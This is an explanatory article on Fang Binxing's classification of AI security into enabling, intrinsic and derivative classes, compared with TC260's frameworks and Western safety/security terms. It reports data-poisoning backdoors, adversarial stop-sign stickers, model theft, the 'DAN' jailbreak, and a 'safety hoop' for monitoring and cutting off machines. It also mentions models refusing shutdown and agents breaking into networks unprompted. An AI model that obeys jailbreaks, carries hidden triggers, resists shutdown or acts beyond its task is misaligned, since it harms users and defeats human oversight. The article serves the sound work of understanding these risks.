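# Fang Binxing's classification of AI security: enabling, intrinsic and derivative

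## Who is Fang Binxing, and how does he arrive at three kinds of AI security?

Fang Binxing's classification of AI security is a Chinese scheme that sorts the security questions raised by artificial intelligence into three classes. Enabling security concerns AI as a tool, whether a defender uses it to spot an intrusion or an attacker uses it to prepare one. Intrinsic security concerns the weaknesses of the AI system itself, such as a model that has learned from data an attacker corrupted. Derivative security concerns the harm that AI causes to people, society or other systems, such as when a driverless car runs someone over. Fang, a network-security engineer, presented his views on the subject in a talk and a book, both in Chinese and both from 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, Fang (2025) uses the English names "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety" for the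 three classes.

### Career and posts

Fang earned his doctorate in computer science at the Harbin Institute of Technology and taught there. In 1999 he joined the state centre that responds to emergencies on China's computer networks, and from 2000 he was its chief engineer and director. In that post he oversaw the development of the system that filters and blocks internet traffic in China, which foreigners call the Great Firewall. Journalists have called him its father. He has publicly defended the system, arguing that web censorship is common around the world.

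He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, China's highest title for engineers. The University of Macau's *Speaker Profile* credits him with six national prizes for scientific and technological progress and lists him as a former president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and of the Cyber Security Association of China. According to the more recent biographical note in his *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, he is senior chief scientist of China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group, and has honorary or advisory posts at Guangzhou University and the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology. He also chairs the Chinese Information Processing Society, a standards committee on network and information security, and a forum on the security of emerging technologies.

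That last post fits his research. The Macau profile lists the security of new technologies in cyberspace, such as cloud computing, among his fields. His argument about AI also starts from new technologies in general.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers typically use "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. They call it a safety failure if a rocket fails because a number has more digits than its hardware can hold, and a security failure if hackers steal a company's customer records. In Chinese, both are failures of *anquan*. A translator who chooses between the two English words each time has to guess which one the writer meant, so some translators write "security" throughout.

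The bibliography of *人工智能安全(精装版)*, a later Chinese book with the same main title as Fang's, illustrates how broad the word *anquan* is. It includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues discuss accidents in machine learning. It also includes papers on stealing a model through its public interface, planting a backdoor in a model by corrupting its training data, and how AI will affect employment. English speakers would mostly treat these as separate subjects, with separate specialists. A Chinese author writing about AI *anquan* can cover all of them, and then needs a way to divide them.

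The Chinese noun *anquan* is hard to translate with a single English word. Fang's Chinese title of 2020 uses it where the title of the English book of 2025 has "security and safety". Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, also use both words together and shorten them to "SS".

### The texts of 2020 and 2025

The outlet Turing AI (图灵人工智能) posted Fang's talk, 人工智能安全之我见 ("My view of AI *anquan*"), on 15 June 2020. The Publishing House of Electronics Industry published the book, 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*"), in Beijing the same year. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had already issued a white paper on AI *anquan* in September 2018, and the technology company Huawei had issued its own a year later.

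Springer published the English book, edited by Fang, on 30 July 2025. It opens with chapters on the development of AI and the AI strategies of various countries, followed by an introduction to AI security and safety and then the chapters on the classes. Fang wrote these with others. The chapter on intrinsic security has four authors, with Zhaoquan Gu as the corresponding author and Fang listed last, and Gu and Fang wrote the closing chapter together. The English wording is therefore the work of a group based in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, and individual phrases may not be Fang's own.

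The enabling class has two Chinese names, *zhuli anquan* (助力安全) and *funeng anquan* (赋能安全), which differ slightly in meaning. *Zhuli* means to lend a hand, and *funeng* means to give someone a capability. The intrinsic class is called *neisheng* (内生), "born within", and the derivative class is called *yansheng* (衍生), "derived" or growing out of something else.

### From two effects to three classes

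In the usual account, Fang begins his derivation by considering how any new technology affects security. The technology has an enabling effect, because it gives both defenders and attackers a new tool, and an accompanying effect, because it brings new problems of its own.

Fang derives enabling security directly from the enabling effect. He divides the accompanying effect into two classes according to who or what is harmed. Harm to the technology itself is a problem of intrinsic security, while harm to someone or something outside it is a problem of derivative security.

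A derivation like this is more appealing than a plain list of hazards because it ought to leave no gaps. A list has to be extended whenever somebody notices a new danger, but here the danger should already fit one of the three categories, since it must come either from the use of the technology as a tool or from the technology's own problems. If it comes from those problems, it must harm either the technology or something else.

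The English book supports part of this account. Its chapter on the intrinsic class, *AI Security*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), directly follows a chapter on AI as a tool for cyberspace security. Gu, Wang and colleagues consider AI "as a new technology" and ask whether it has security problems of its own, which is the same step from the enabling effect to the accompanying one. Starting "from the internal perspective", they describe an AI system as a complicated assembly of data, software framework, algorithm, model and day-to-day operation, and say that a weakness in any of these parts can cause security problems. They call this vulnerability "AI intrinsic security (AI security for short)".

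This definition differs slightly from the usual one, because Gu and colleagues classify a case by where the weakness lies rather than by who is harmed. The two definitions usually give the same answer. For example, if a thief copies a company's model, both the weakness and the damage are on the AI side. But suppose an attacker sticks a few patches on a road sign, the vision model of a driverless car misreads the sign, and the car hits a pedestrian. This case is intrinsic by Gu and colleagues' definition, because the weakness is in the model, but derivative by the usual one, because the victim is a person in the street.

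Probably the best way to reconcile the two is to use the classes to sort problems rather than incidents. The crash then involves two problems. Engineers have to make the model harder to fool, which is intrinsic work, and somebody has to make sure that a fooled model cannot kill anyone, which is derivative work. One event can then fall into both classes without harm, although this would make it harder to count accidents by class.

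Nothing in the derivation is specific to AI, and the same steps would work for cloud computing. Defenders can rent computing power to search their logs for signs of a break-in, and attackers can rent it to guess passwords, so there is an enabling effect on both sides. A flaw that lets one customer read another's files is a weakness of the cloud itself, so it is intrinsic. If the provider's servers fail and a hospital has to turn patients away, the harm is derivative. The derivation alone therefore gives no reason to worry more about AI than about rented servers. Whatever is special about AI, such as a machine's ability to act without a person in charge, has to come from what is placed in each class.

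### The English names

The three English names are less exact than the Chinese ones. "AI for security" sounds like defence only, although the enabling class also includes attackers' use of AI. "AI security" is short for the intrinsic class in the chapter by Gu and colleagues, but in the title of Gu and Fang's *The Future of AI Security* (2025) it seems to stand for the whole field, much as *anquan* would in Chinese. That paper discusses the future of both "AI security and AI safety".

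| Chinese name | English name in the 2025 book | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 助力安全 or 赋能安全 (enabling security) | AI for security | AI as a tool with which people defend or attack other systems |
| 内生安全 (intrinsic security) | AI security | Weaknesses of the AI system itself |
| 衍生安全 (derivative security) | AI safety | Harm that AI causes outside itself, to people, society or other systems |

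## What falls under enabling, intrinsic and derivative security?

### Enabling security: AI in defence and attack

Every login and connection on a computer network leaves a record, so defenders have far more to read than they can manage. A break-in may show up as a few odd entries among millions. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021) want to use AI for this work because it copes well with huge volumes of real-time data from many sources. They concentrate on detecting attacks and on building a dynamic, scalable "cyberspace security knowledge brain".

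Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Security Issues*, write that AI can also reduce both missed intrusions and false alarms, forecast threats and search for malicious code. False alarms are a serious problem because an analyst who receives hundreds a day soon stops checking them. Some defensive uses protect ordinary people rather than networks. Ji Xiaoyu, in the Zhejiang University lecture *专题2 人工智能及其安全*, describes a system that detects fraudulent phone calls with up to 90% accuracy and Google's email filter, which recognises 99.9% of spam and phishing messages.

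Attackers can use the same technology. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) analyse three kinds of attack in *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*: floods of traffic that AI directs at a service to knock it offline, deception that tricks people into giving access, and malicious code aimed at a chosen target. They expect later attacks to adapt to the defender's situation to stay hidden, to coordinate without a central controller, and to evolve. They recommend an AI system for both attack and defence, to reach "equivalent capabilities", and testing the tools against each other.

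Some uses of AI help both defenders and attackers. For example, an AI system that searches ordinary software for flaws can help developers repair them or attackers exploit them. These flaws do not fall under intrinsic security, because the software that contains them is not AI.

AI does not necessarily help attackers and defenders equally. Drawing on benchmarks, a literature review, experiments and a survey of experts, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that AI's capabilities and uses were more advanced in attack than in defence. One reason was that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) in early 2025 planned inflexibly and struggled with specialist tools, which defenders particularly need. Later agents may not share these weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-driven attacks as increasingly hard to notice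 and quick to change.

### Intrinsic security: five parts that can fail

Gu and colleagues divide intrinsic security into the security of data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. These parts roughly follow the stages of building and running an AI system. Developers collect data, write their program with a software framework and choose a learning algorithm, which turns the data into a model. Someone then has to run the model as a service. The cases below come from outside the book, and some could fit more than one part.

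Training data can be wrong by accident, but an attacker can also poison them, which means planting material so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents that taught language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough, both for a small model and for one trained on more than twenty times as much text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would be very hard with a large model. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests can easily miss it because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

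A framework is ready-made software that developers use to build and train models. It has the same kinds of weaknesses as other software, but a great many AI systems depend on the same few frameworks. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could receive the attacker's package instead of the real component. The package copied files from their machines, and the attacker did not need access to a model or its training data.

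The algorithm is the procedure by which a system learns and reaches its answers. Its best-known weakness is the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their image classifier then classified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Several models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image, so the fault probably lies in how such systems learn rather than in one badly trained model, although it could also be called a weakness of the model.

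Thieves can try to copy the model itself because it is valuable. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Fang co-wrote, notes that theft is difficult to detect because a stolen model keeps working as before, so monitoring for abnormal behaviour doesn't reveal the theft. The paper therefore recommends active defences, such as decoys that lure attackers into revealing themselves.

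Operation covers what can go wrong once people are using the system. In March 2023, for example, a bug in software that OpenAI used to run ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The language model did not cause the leak, so a better model would not have prevented it.

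The ChatGPT leak also had no attacker behind it. Most examples of intrinsic security involve an attacker, but the class includes failures without one. Li and colleagues distinguish spontaneous risks, which arise when a model works outside the range in which it is reliable, from induced risks, which come from an attacker. A chatbot making up a fact is an example of a spontaneous risk. Defences against attackers do little about spontaneous failures, so a developer has to address both kinds of risk.

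The usual way to harden a model against adversarial examples is to train it on them. In a comparison of methods, Li and colleagues put the extra training cost at 50% to 2,000% and the loss of accuracy at 5% to 20%. A carmaker that hardens its vision model may therefore make it worse at reading ordinary road signs. If nobody can remove the weakness without too much extra training or loss of accuracy, somebody has to limit the damage it can do, which is a matter of derivative security.

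### Derivative security: the AIA and the safety hoop

Derivative security is the broadest of the three classes because it covers harm to anything outside the AI system. Examples include a robot crushing a worker's hand and a trading program disrupting a stock exchange. The harm need not be physical, and it can occur without the AI malfunctioning. Fang includes a study of ethical rules for AI in the English book, and he also analyses one source of harm in detail, the "artificial intelligence actant" (AIA). An AIA is an AI system that can act in the world, such as a robot or a driverless car. A program that only recommends a film leaves the decision to a person, whereas a driverless car brakes or fails to brake by itself, and someone may notice its mistake too late to prevent harm.

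An AIA is dangerous only if it can act, its actions go wrong, and nobody can stop it in time. The risk of its actions going wrong can be spontaneous, as when a kitchen robot mistakes a hand for a piece of dough, or induced, as when someone tricks the robot into attacking a guest. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控): the machine no longer works according to its rules or to what people want, or people can no longer operate and manage it. A robot that drops plates is out of control only in the first sense, as long as its owner can switch it off.

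The safety hoop (保险箍) is Fang's proposed safeguard for keeping an AIA under human control. The name will probably remind Chinese readers of the novel *Journey to the West*, in which the Monkey King wears a golden band on his head. He keeps his powers, but when he misbehaves, the monk he serves can recite a spell that tightens the band until he gives in. The comparison suggests a restraint that leaves a machine's abilities intact and takes effect only when the machine gets out of control.

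A diagram by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how such a hoop might work in embodied intelligence, meaning AI with a physical body. The machine receives requests to bake a tray of bread, turn on the television and "hurt the person in front of you". The last, malicious request is a jailbreak, an instruction that gets around a model's safety training. The diagram includes a "firewall" for embodied intelligence and an "embodied intelligence safety hoop", along with the words "anomaly monitoring, emergency cut-off". The hoop therefore appears to be a last line of defence that would monitor the machine and stop it if it behaved abnormally, whether or not anyone understood why the model had made that decision.

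The advantage of this approach over repairing the model is that engineers only have to recognise a dangerous movement, not foresee every altered sign or malicious request. But the hoop must detect the movement early enough, and stopping must be safe. A robot arm can usually freeze where it is, but a driverless car that cuts its engine in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident.

### Does a hoop fit software agents?

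A more basic objection is that the most capable AI systems of 2026 have no body. Yang (2024), in *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, quotes an international standard that defines an AI agent as an automated system that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. This covers both robots and programs that book flights. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes agents that plan, use tools, open files, keep a memory and act across digital environments. Such agents also worry people in Fang's own academy, including Wu Hequan, who discussed how to reduce their risks in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

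A software agent is harder to cut off than a robot. A robot is in one place and has motors, so engineers know where to put the cut-off. An agent may run as many copies on other people's computers, and it acts through email accounts, payment services and company databases. Its abnormal behaviour is also harder to recognise. A robot arm swinging at someone's head is obviously dangerous, but a transfer to a thief looks much like a payment to a supplier. Stopping the agent does not reverse transfers it has already made.

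Physical and digital agents are also hard to separate. Yang expects them to work together, with physical agents supplying data about the world and digital agents planning what the physical ones do. A hoop on a warehouse robot might then stop a dangerous movement while the program that planned the movement goes on to direct the next robot.

Defenders of the hoop can reply that its two functions, monitoring an AI and cutting it off, do not require the AI to have a body. For a software agent, withdrawing its passwords and its permission to spend money would be equivalent to cutting the power. Li and colleagues want operators to monitor AI systems at the level of hardware, model and application, and to restore an earlier version of a model after a failure. All of this would work for software. Fang also offers methods for assessing and testing an AIA, and testing before release does not require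 a body either. Gu and Fang ask how to prevent and control AI safety threats in general, not only those from robots.

Given this reply, the idea of a hoop still holds, but the hard part of the design remains, which is deciding which digital actions count as abnormal and which need a person's approval because they can't be reversed. The diagram by Li and colleagues explicitly links the hoop to embodied intelligence, which suggests that robots were still the main case in 2026.

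Software agents also make it harder to separate enabling from derivative security. If a company tells an agent to break into the company's own network to test its defences, the agent may do so unaided, but it is still a tool because people set it the task, so the case falls under enabling security. If an agent broke into a network that nobody had asked it to attack, the harm would be derivative, even if every step of the break-in were the same. An investigator would therefore need to know what the agent's user wanted, which the records of the break-in alone may not show.

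### One road sign, three classes

Ji describes a driverless car that drives past a stop sign because someone has slightly altered the sign and the car mistakes it for a green light. If the attacker used AI to design the alteration and the car hit a cyclist, the use of AI would fall under enabling security, the misreading under intrinsic security and the injury under derivative security.

Here too, the classes apply to aspects of an event rather than the whole event. If the story were slightly different, some of these aspects could occur without the others.

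| Case | Enabling | Intrinsic | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters the sign with the help of AI, and the car misreads it and hits a cyclist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snow covers part of the sign, and the car misreads it and hits a cyclist | No | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker alters the sign with the help of AI, and the car misreads it but an emergency brake prevents a crash | Yes | Yes | No |
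| Researchers find a flaw in ordinary software with AI and report it | Yes | No | No |
| A driverless taxi works perfectly and its former driver loses a job | No | No | Yes |

The enabling column is the hardest to fill in. Attackers usually compute a pattern that will fool a vision model instead of finding one by hand, and people may disagree about whether that computation counts as using AI. The answer changes the attack's classification, but not the problems it causes for the carmaker or the cyclist.

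The same overlap appears when AI is used for defence. Jia and colleagues rightly include the security of AI technologies themselves among the things to evaluate in network defence. A hospital may use AI to detect intruders, which is enabling security. But the detector is itself a model with an intrinsic weakness, because an attacker can disguise malicious traffic as an adversarial example. If the attacker gets through and the hospital has to cancel operations, the patients suffer a derivative harm. A buyer who considers only enabling security will overlook these risks.

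## How do Fang's later work and China's official frameworks divide the risks?

### The white paper of 2018

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) treated AI as both a danger and a means of protection before Fang did, in a white paper of September 2018. According to the excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), CAICT divided AI *anquan* into security risks, security applications and security management. The risks include those to networks, data, algorithms and online information, as well as unemployment, personal injury and military use. The applications include detecting intrusions and malware, but also censoring online content and monitoring public opinion, which few English speakers would count as computer security. Management covers laws, standards, testing and training.

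Fang's scheme separates the risks more clearly. CAICT's "cybersecurity risks" include both flaws in machine learning frameworks and attackers who use AI. These need different remedies, since developers can patch a framework, but a bank facing attackers who use AI has to strengthen its own network. Fang puts the flawed framework under intrinsic security and the attackers under enabling security, together with the defenders who use the same tools. The unemployment and injuries go under derivative security. Management has no equivalent among his classes because it is a response to problems, not a kind of problem. Fang's 2020 scheme was therefore new mainly in its arrangement and the reasoning behind it.

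### Two classes for language models

Five years later, Fang co-wrote *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different division. It sorts the risks of large language models into intrinsic security and application security. Fang is the last of the five authors. The first author, Jia Kun, is not the Jia who led the 2021 paper on AI in network defence.

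Jia and colleagues argue that a language model is both a technical and a social system, so its risks come from internal complexity and external interaction. Developers repeatedly reshape a model's knowledge and abilities through training, and biased data, uncertain algorithms and conflicting training goals inevitably produce side effects, such as made-up facts. A model also has to accept prompts and requests from outsiders, which lets them trigger, exploit or amplify its flaws. Jia and colleagues compare intrinsic security to a person's constitution and application security to the immune system.

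They say intrinsic security requires a system that keeps working well under varied conditions, since nobody can remove all uncertainty from a model, while application security requires barriers against known threats.

"Intrinsic" is much narrower here than in the English book, where it covers any weakness of the AI system itself. Jia and colleagues move poisoned data, adversarial examples and model theft to application security because an outsider causes them. Only four categories remain intrinsic: made-up facts and faulty logic, bias, answers beyond the model's competence or without a traceable basis, and leaks of sensitive information. This boundary is close to the one Li and colleagues draw between spontaneous and induced risks.

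The classification of honest mistakes is unclear. Jia and colleagues first include mistaken use and changes in the environment under application security, but they later require a clear intention to attack. Suppose a nurse misreads a chatbot's correct answer and gives a patient the wrong dose. By the later definition this isn't an application risk, and it isn't an intrinsic one because the model worked properly.

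The paper does not include the enabling and derivative classes. Defenders' use of AI is outside its subject, and it covers attackers' use only in part, for example where someone sets up a service to generate illegal content. Harm to people, previously a class of its own, is now part of how the paper measures a risk's severity. If a hiring model discriminates against women, the bias is an intrinsic risk, and the harm to the applicants raises the risk's score.

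The English book uses all three classes and came out in July 2025, between the paper's submission in June and its revision in September, so the paper's two-part division does not mean that Fang has given them up. The division may just suit a paper about the risks of one kind of AI system.

### Risk label cards

Jia and colleagues apply their division using "risk label cards", standard forms for describing individual cases. Each card records what happened, whether the risk is intrinsic or application-related, what triggered it, how far it could spread, and how hard it is to detect and prevent. It also describes technical and social features of the case, such as the model's training and the rules that apply to it. They drew these features from 219 papers and reports.

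Their sample card describes "DAN" ("do anything now"), a role that users told ChatGPT to play so that it would ignore its restrictions. The card classes this as an application risk. It required no technical knowledge and spread quickly on social media. The original wording is easy to recognise, but human reviewers can find variants that are hard to detect automatically.

Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, filled in the cards. If their answers differed too much, three human experts reviewed the card. In a trial with 100 cases, agreement between labels rose from 0.74 with human labelling alone to 0.89 with the combined method, where 1 is perfect agreement. The labels could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

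Jia and colleagues kept 523 cards for cases from 2021 to 2024, 255 of them intrinsic and 268 application-related. They sorted them into 28 types of risk and found that every type fell into one of these two categories. This is weak support for the division, because the cards already included a question about which category each case belonged to.

### How the scoring works

Jia and colleagues then grade the risks with a modified version of DREAD, a method for rating threats to software. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each receives a score from 1 to 9, and two formulas combine the scores:

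- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

Experts set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. An impact above 7 is severe, one above 3 and up to 7 is moderate, and anything lower is minor. The same limits divide likelihood into frequent, probable and occasional. A risk with severe impact is high if it is frequent or probable, and medium if it is occasional. A risk with moderate impact is medium if it is frequent or probable, and low if it is occasional. A risk with minor impact is always low.

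In one of their real cases, researchers asked a chatbot built into a search engine ten questions about each of the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. Experts found that only 54% of the answers they rated agreed with the scientific consensus. They judged that 42% could cause mild or moderate harm and 22% could cause severe harm or death.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 9 | A wrong answer could kill a patient |
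| Reproducibility | 7 | The errors recur across drugs and questions |
| Exploitability | 8 | Anyone can trigger the risk with an ordinary question |
| Affected users | 9 | Very many people look up health information online |
| Discoverability | 6 | Patients find it hard to spot errors in fluent answers |

The impact is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9, and the likelihood is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2. The risk is therefore severe and frequent, which makes it high.

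This result doesn't depend on the exact scores. The likelihood is just above the threshold for "frequent", but a severe risk rated "probable" also counts as high. If the score for affected users fell from 9 to 5, the impact would still be severe, at 7.4.

Discoverability causes a more serious problem, because a risk that is harder to notice gets a lower score, which reduces its likelihood and can never increase its impact. If patients had almost no chance of spotting the chatbot's errors, the discoverability score might fall to 1 and the likelihood to 6.2, even though the patients would be in greater danger. Elsewhere, Jia and colleagues treat concealment as making a risk worse, for example with poisoned training data, but their formula does not reflect this.

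The method also leaves out catastrophic risks. Jia and colleagues argue that language models still operate in controlled, predictable settings, so three grades are enough, and that experts should assess possible catastrophes separately. The premise about settings is harder to defend in 2026, now that agents built on such models act on their own across many systems.

One of the projects that funded the paper studied a "safety hoop" (保险箍) for the national supervision of large models. Researchers have therefore used the term for more than robots, although the paper does not develop the idea.

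### The official framework and its three versions

China's main official classification comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its framework is guidance, not law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) separates inherent risks from risks in application. "Inherent" is the official English for *neisheng*, the word translated here as "intrinsic". The inherent class covers risks from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems, including poisoning, adversarial examples and theft. The application class covers fake content, AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making weapons, accidents involving self-driving cars, and damage to the social order. It also includes the possibility that AI might try to seize control from humans, which TC260 lists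 under "ethical risks".

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the overall structure but refined the classification and introduced principles for grading risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says that version 1.0 concentrated on intrinsic and application risks, while version 2.0 also covered derivative risks, including those to employment and ethics. Version 1.0 had already mentioned employment and ethics, but under application risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also see growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

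TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes, each based on a description of AI. As information technology, AI has technical weaknesses, which are intrinsic risks. As a tool, people can use it mistakenly or maliciously, which leads to application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it can disrupt society, the environment and ethics, or even escape human control. These are derivative risks, which the English table of contents also calls "secondary".

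TC260's intrinsic and derivative classes have the same Chinese names as Fang's but different contents. If a robot injures a worker, Fang classes the injury as derivative, whereas TC260 lists such accidents under application. The committee also counts foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as intrinsic risks, although a trade restriction does not seem to be a weakness of AI itself.

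| Problem | Fang's three classes | Jia and colleagues | TC260, version 1.0 | TC260, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons training data | Intrinsic | Application | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| A chatbot makes up a fact | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| A criminal uses AI to attack a network | Enabling | No separate class | Application | Application |
| A robot injures a worker | Derivative | Outside the subject | Application | Application |
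| AI escapes human control | Derivative | No separate class | Application | Derivative |

Version 3.0 has a section on agents and another on robots. Wen explains in the interview with CCTV News that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. The added detail also spreads loss of control across all three classes of risk. A model that refuses to shut down is an intrinsic risk, an agent that breaks into a network unprompted is an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether is a derivative risk. A regulator assessing how well China is prepared for loss of control would have to look at all three classes.

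### Another meaning of *neisheng anquan*

Wu Jiangxing, a Chinese communications engineer, and his school use *neisheng anquan* (内生安全), which they usually translate as "endogenous safety and security", in a different sense. They hold that all hardware and software has hidden side effects, which they call endogenous problems. An attacker or an accident can trigger them, and repairing one flaw at a time will never remove them all.

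But the school also uses *neisheng anquan* to mean the protection that a system gains from its own design, whereas Fang uses the term for a class of problems to solve.

The school's main method is to have several differently built components do the same job and compare their results. In a driverless car, three different vision models might process the same altered stop sign. If one classifies it as a speed limit sign and the other two as a stop sign, the car stops. Engineers can use this method without knowing in advance how an attacker would alter the sign, as long as the models fail in different ways. That is hard to guarantee, because the same adversarial example often fools models with different designs.

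Wu's school and Fang both treat poisoned data and adversarial examples as *neisheng* problems, so their uses of the term overlap. But a Chinese company that advertises *neisheng anquan* may mean either that it protects AI models or that it builds redundancy into ordinary web servers.

### Did Fang influence the official classes?

The sections of versions 1.0 and 3.0 that set out the risk classes do not credit Fang or anyone else. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the organisations that helped draft version 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It names no individuals. For version 2.0, Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) likewise mentions only professional institutions, research organisations and companies.

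One of the principles in version 3.0 uses words that appear in the Chinese names of Fang's three classes. It refers to risks that are *neisheng* in the technology, *funeng* in its application and *yansheng* as they spread. Fang is so well known in Chinese network security that some of the drafters had probably come across his book.

But all three words are common in Chinese. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) uses *neisheng anquan* and *yansheng anquan* in its headings and *funeng* for the spread of AI through industry, and its preface presents the report as a continuation of CAICT's earlier work. Wu's school uses *neisheng* for a different theory. The drafters could therefore have taken the words from Fang, from someone else or from ordinary technical language. A missing citation does not rule out Fang's influence either, because even Jia and colleagues, including Fang himself, cite none of his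 earlier writings in their 48 references.

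## How does the classification compare with Western divisions of AI safety and AI security?

### Unintended harm and deliberate attack

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and English-speaking researchers do not agree on how to use the two English words. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose calling an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, the environment or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They call a system secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operation.

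They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether anything has changed. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

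The example shows why sorting by intent makes sense. Engineers can estimate how often heavy rain will blind a car's camera, and the rain will not change in response to their repairs, but an attacker will look for whatever the repairs missed.

Lin and colleagues classify misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted, as a safety problem. They trace the broad use of "AI safety" to worries in the mid-2000s about danger from future machines more capable than people, rather than from hackers. Some researchers still use "safety" for nearly everything, including crimes that people commit with AI. Others count resistance to adversarial examples as safety, although these usually come from an attacker.

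### The UK institute's change of name

On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science organisation and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

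Lin and colleagues use "security" to mean protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas the government mainly uses it to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI. A model that is impossible to steal or tamper with could still help a customer plan a fraud.

It is unclear how much the institute itself changed. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. But according to eWeek, the institute's stated goal at its launch in November 2023 was to explore "all the risks", including social harms. The official aim therefore became narrower, though the daily work may not have changed.

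Kyle also warns in the statement that risks may come "from the models themselves", without anyone misusing them, and gives the institute a role in addressing those risks. So although the institute has "security" in its name, it is also responsible for what Lin and colleagues call safety.

### Where the classes match

The closest Western match for Fang's enabling class comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of guidance for organisations, sets out three areas of work. "Secure" means protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, "Defend" means using AI to improve its defences, and "Thwart" means withstanding attackers who use AI.

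The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, describes the subject as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity". This is nearly the same pair as "AI security" and "AI for security" in Fang's English book. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use in place of "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The project's subject has not changed. In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft.

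Fang's enabling class combines what NIST separates into Defend and Thwart. NIST's separation helps an organisation plan its work, since buying a better intrusion detector is a different job from preparing staff for phone calls in a cloned voice. Fang's grouping makes it easier to see that attackers and defenders can use the same tool. NIST addresses only defenders, while Fang and his co-authors recommended in 2021 that defenders build an AI system for both attack and defence.

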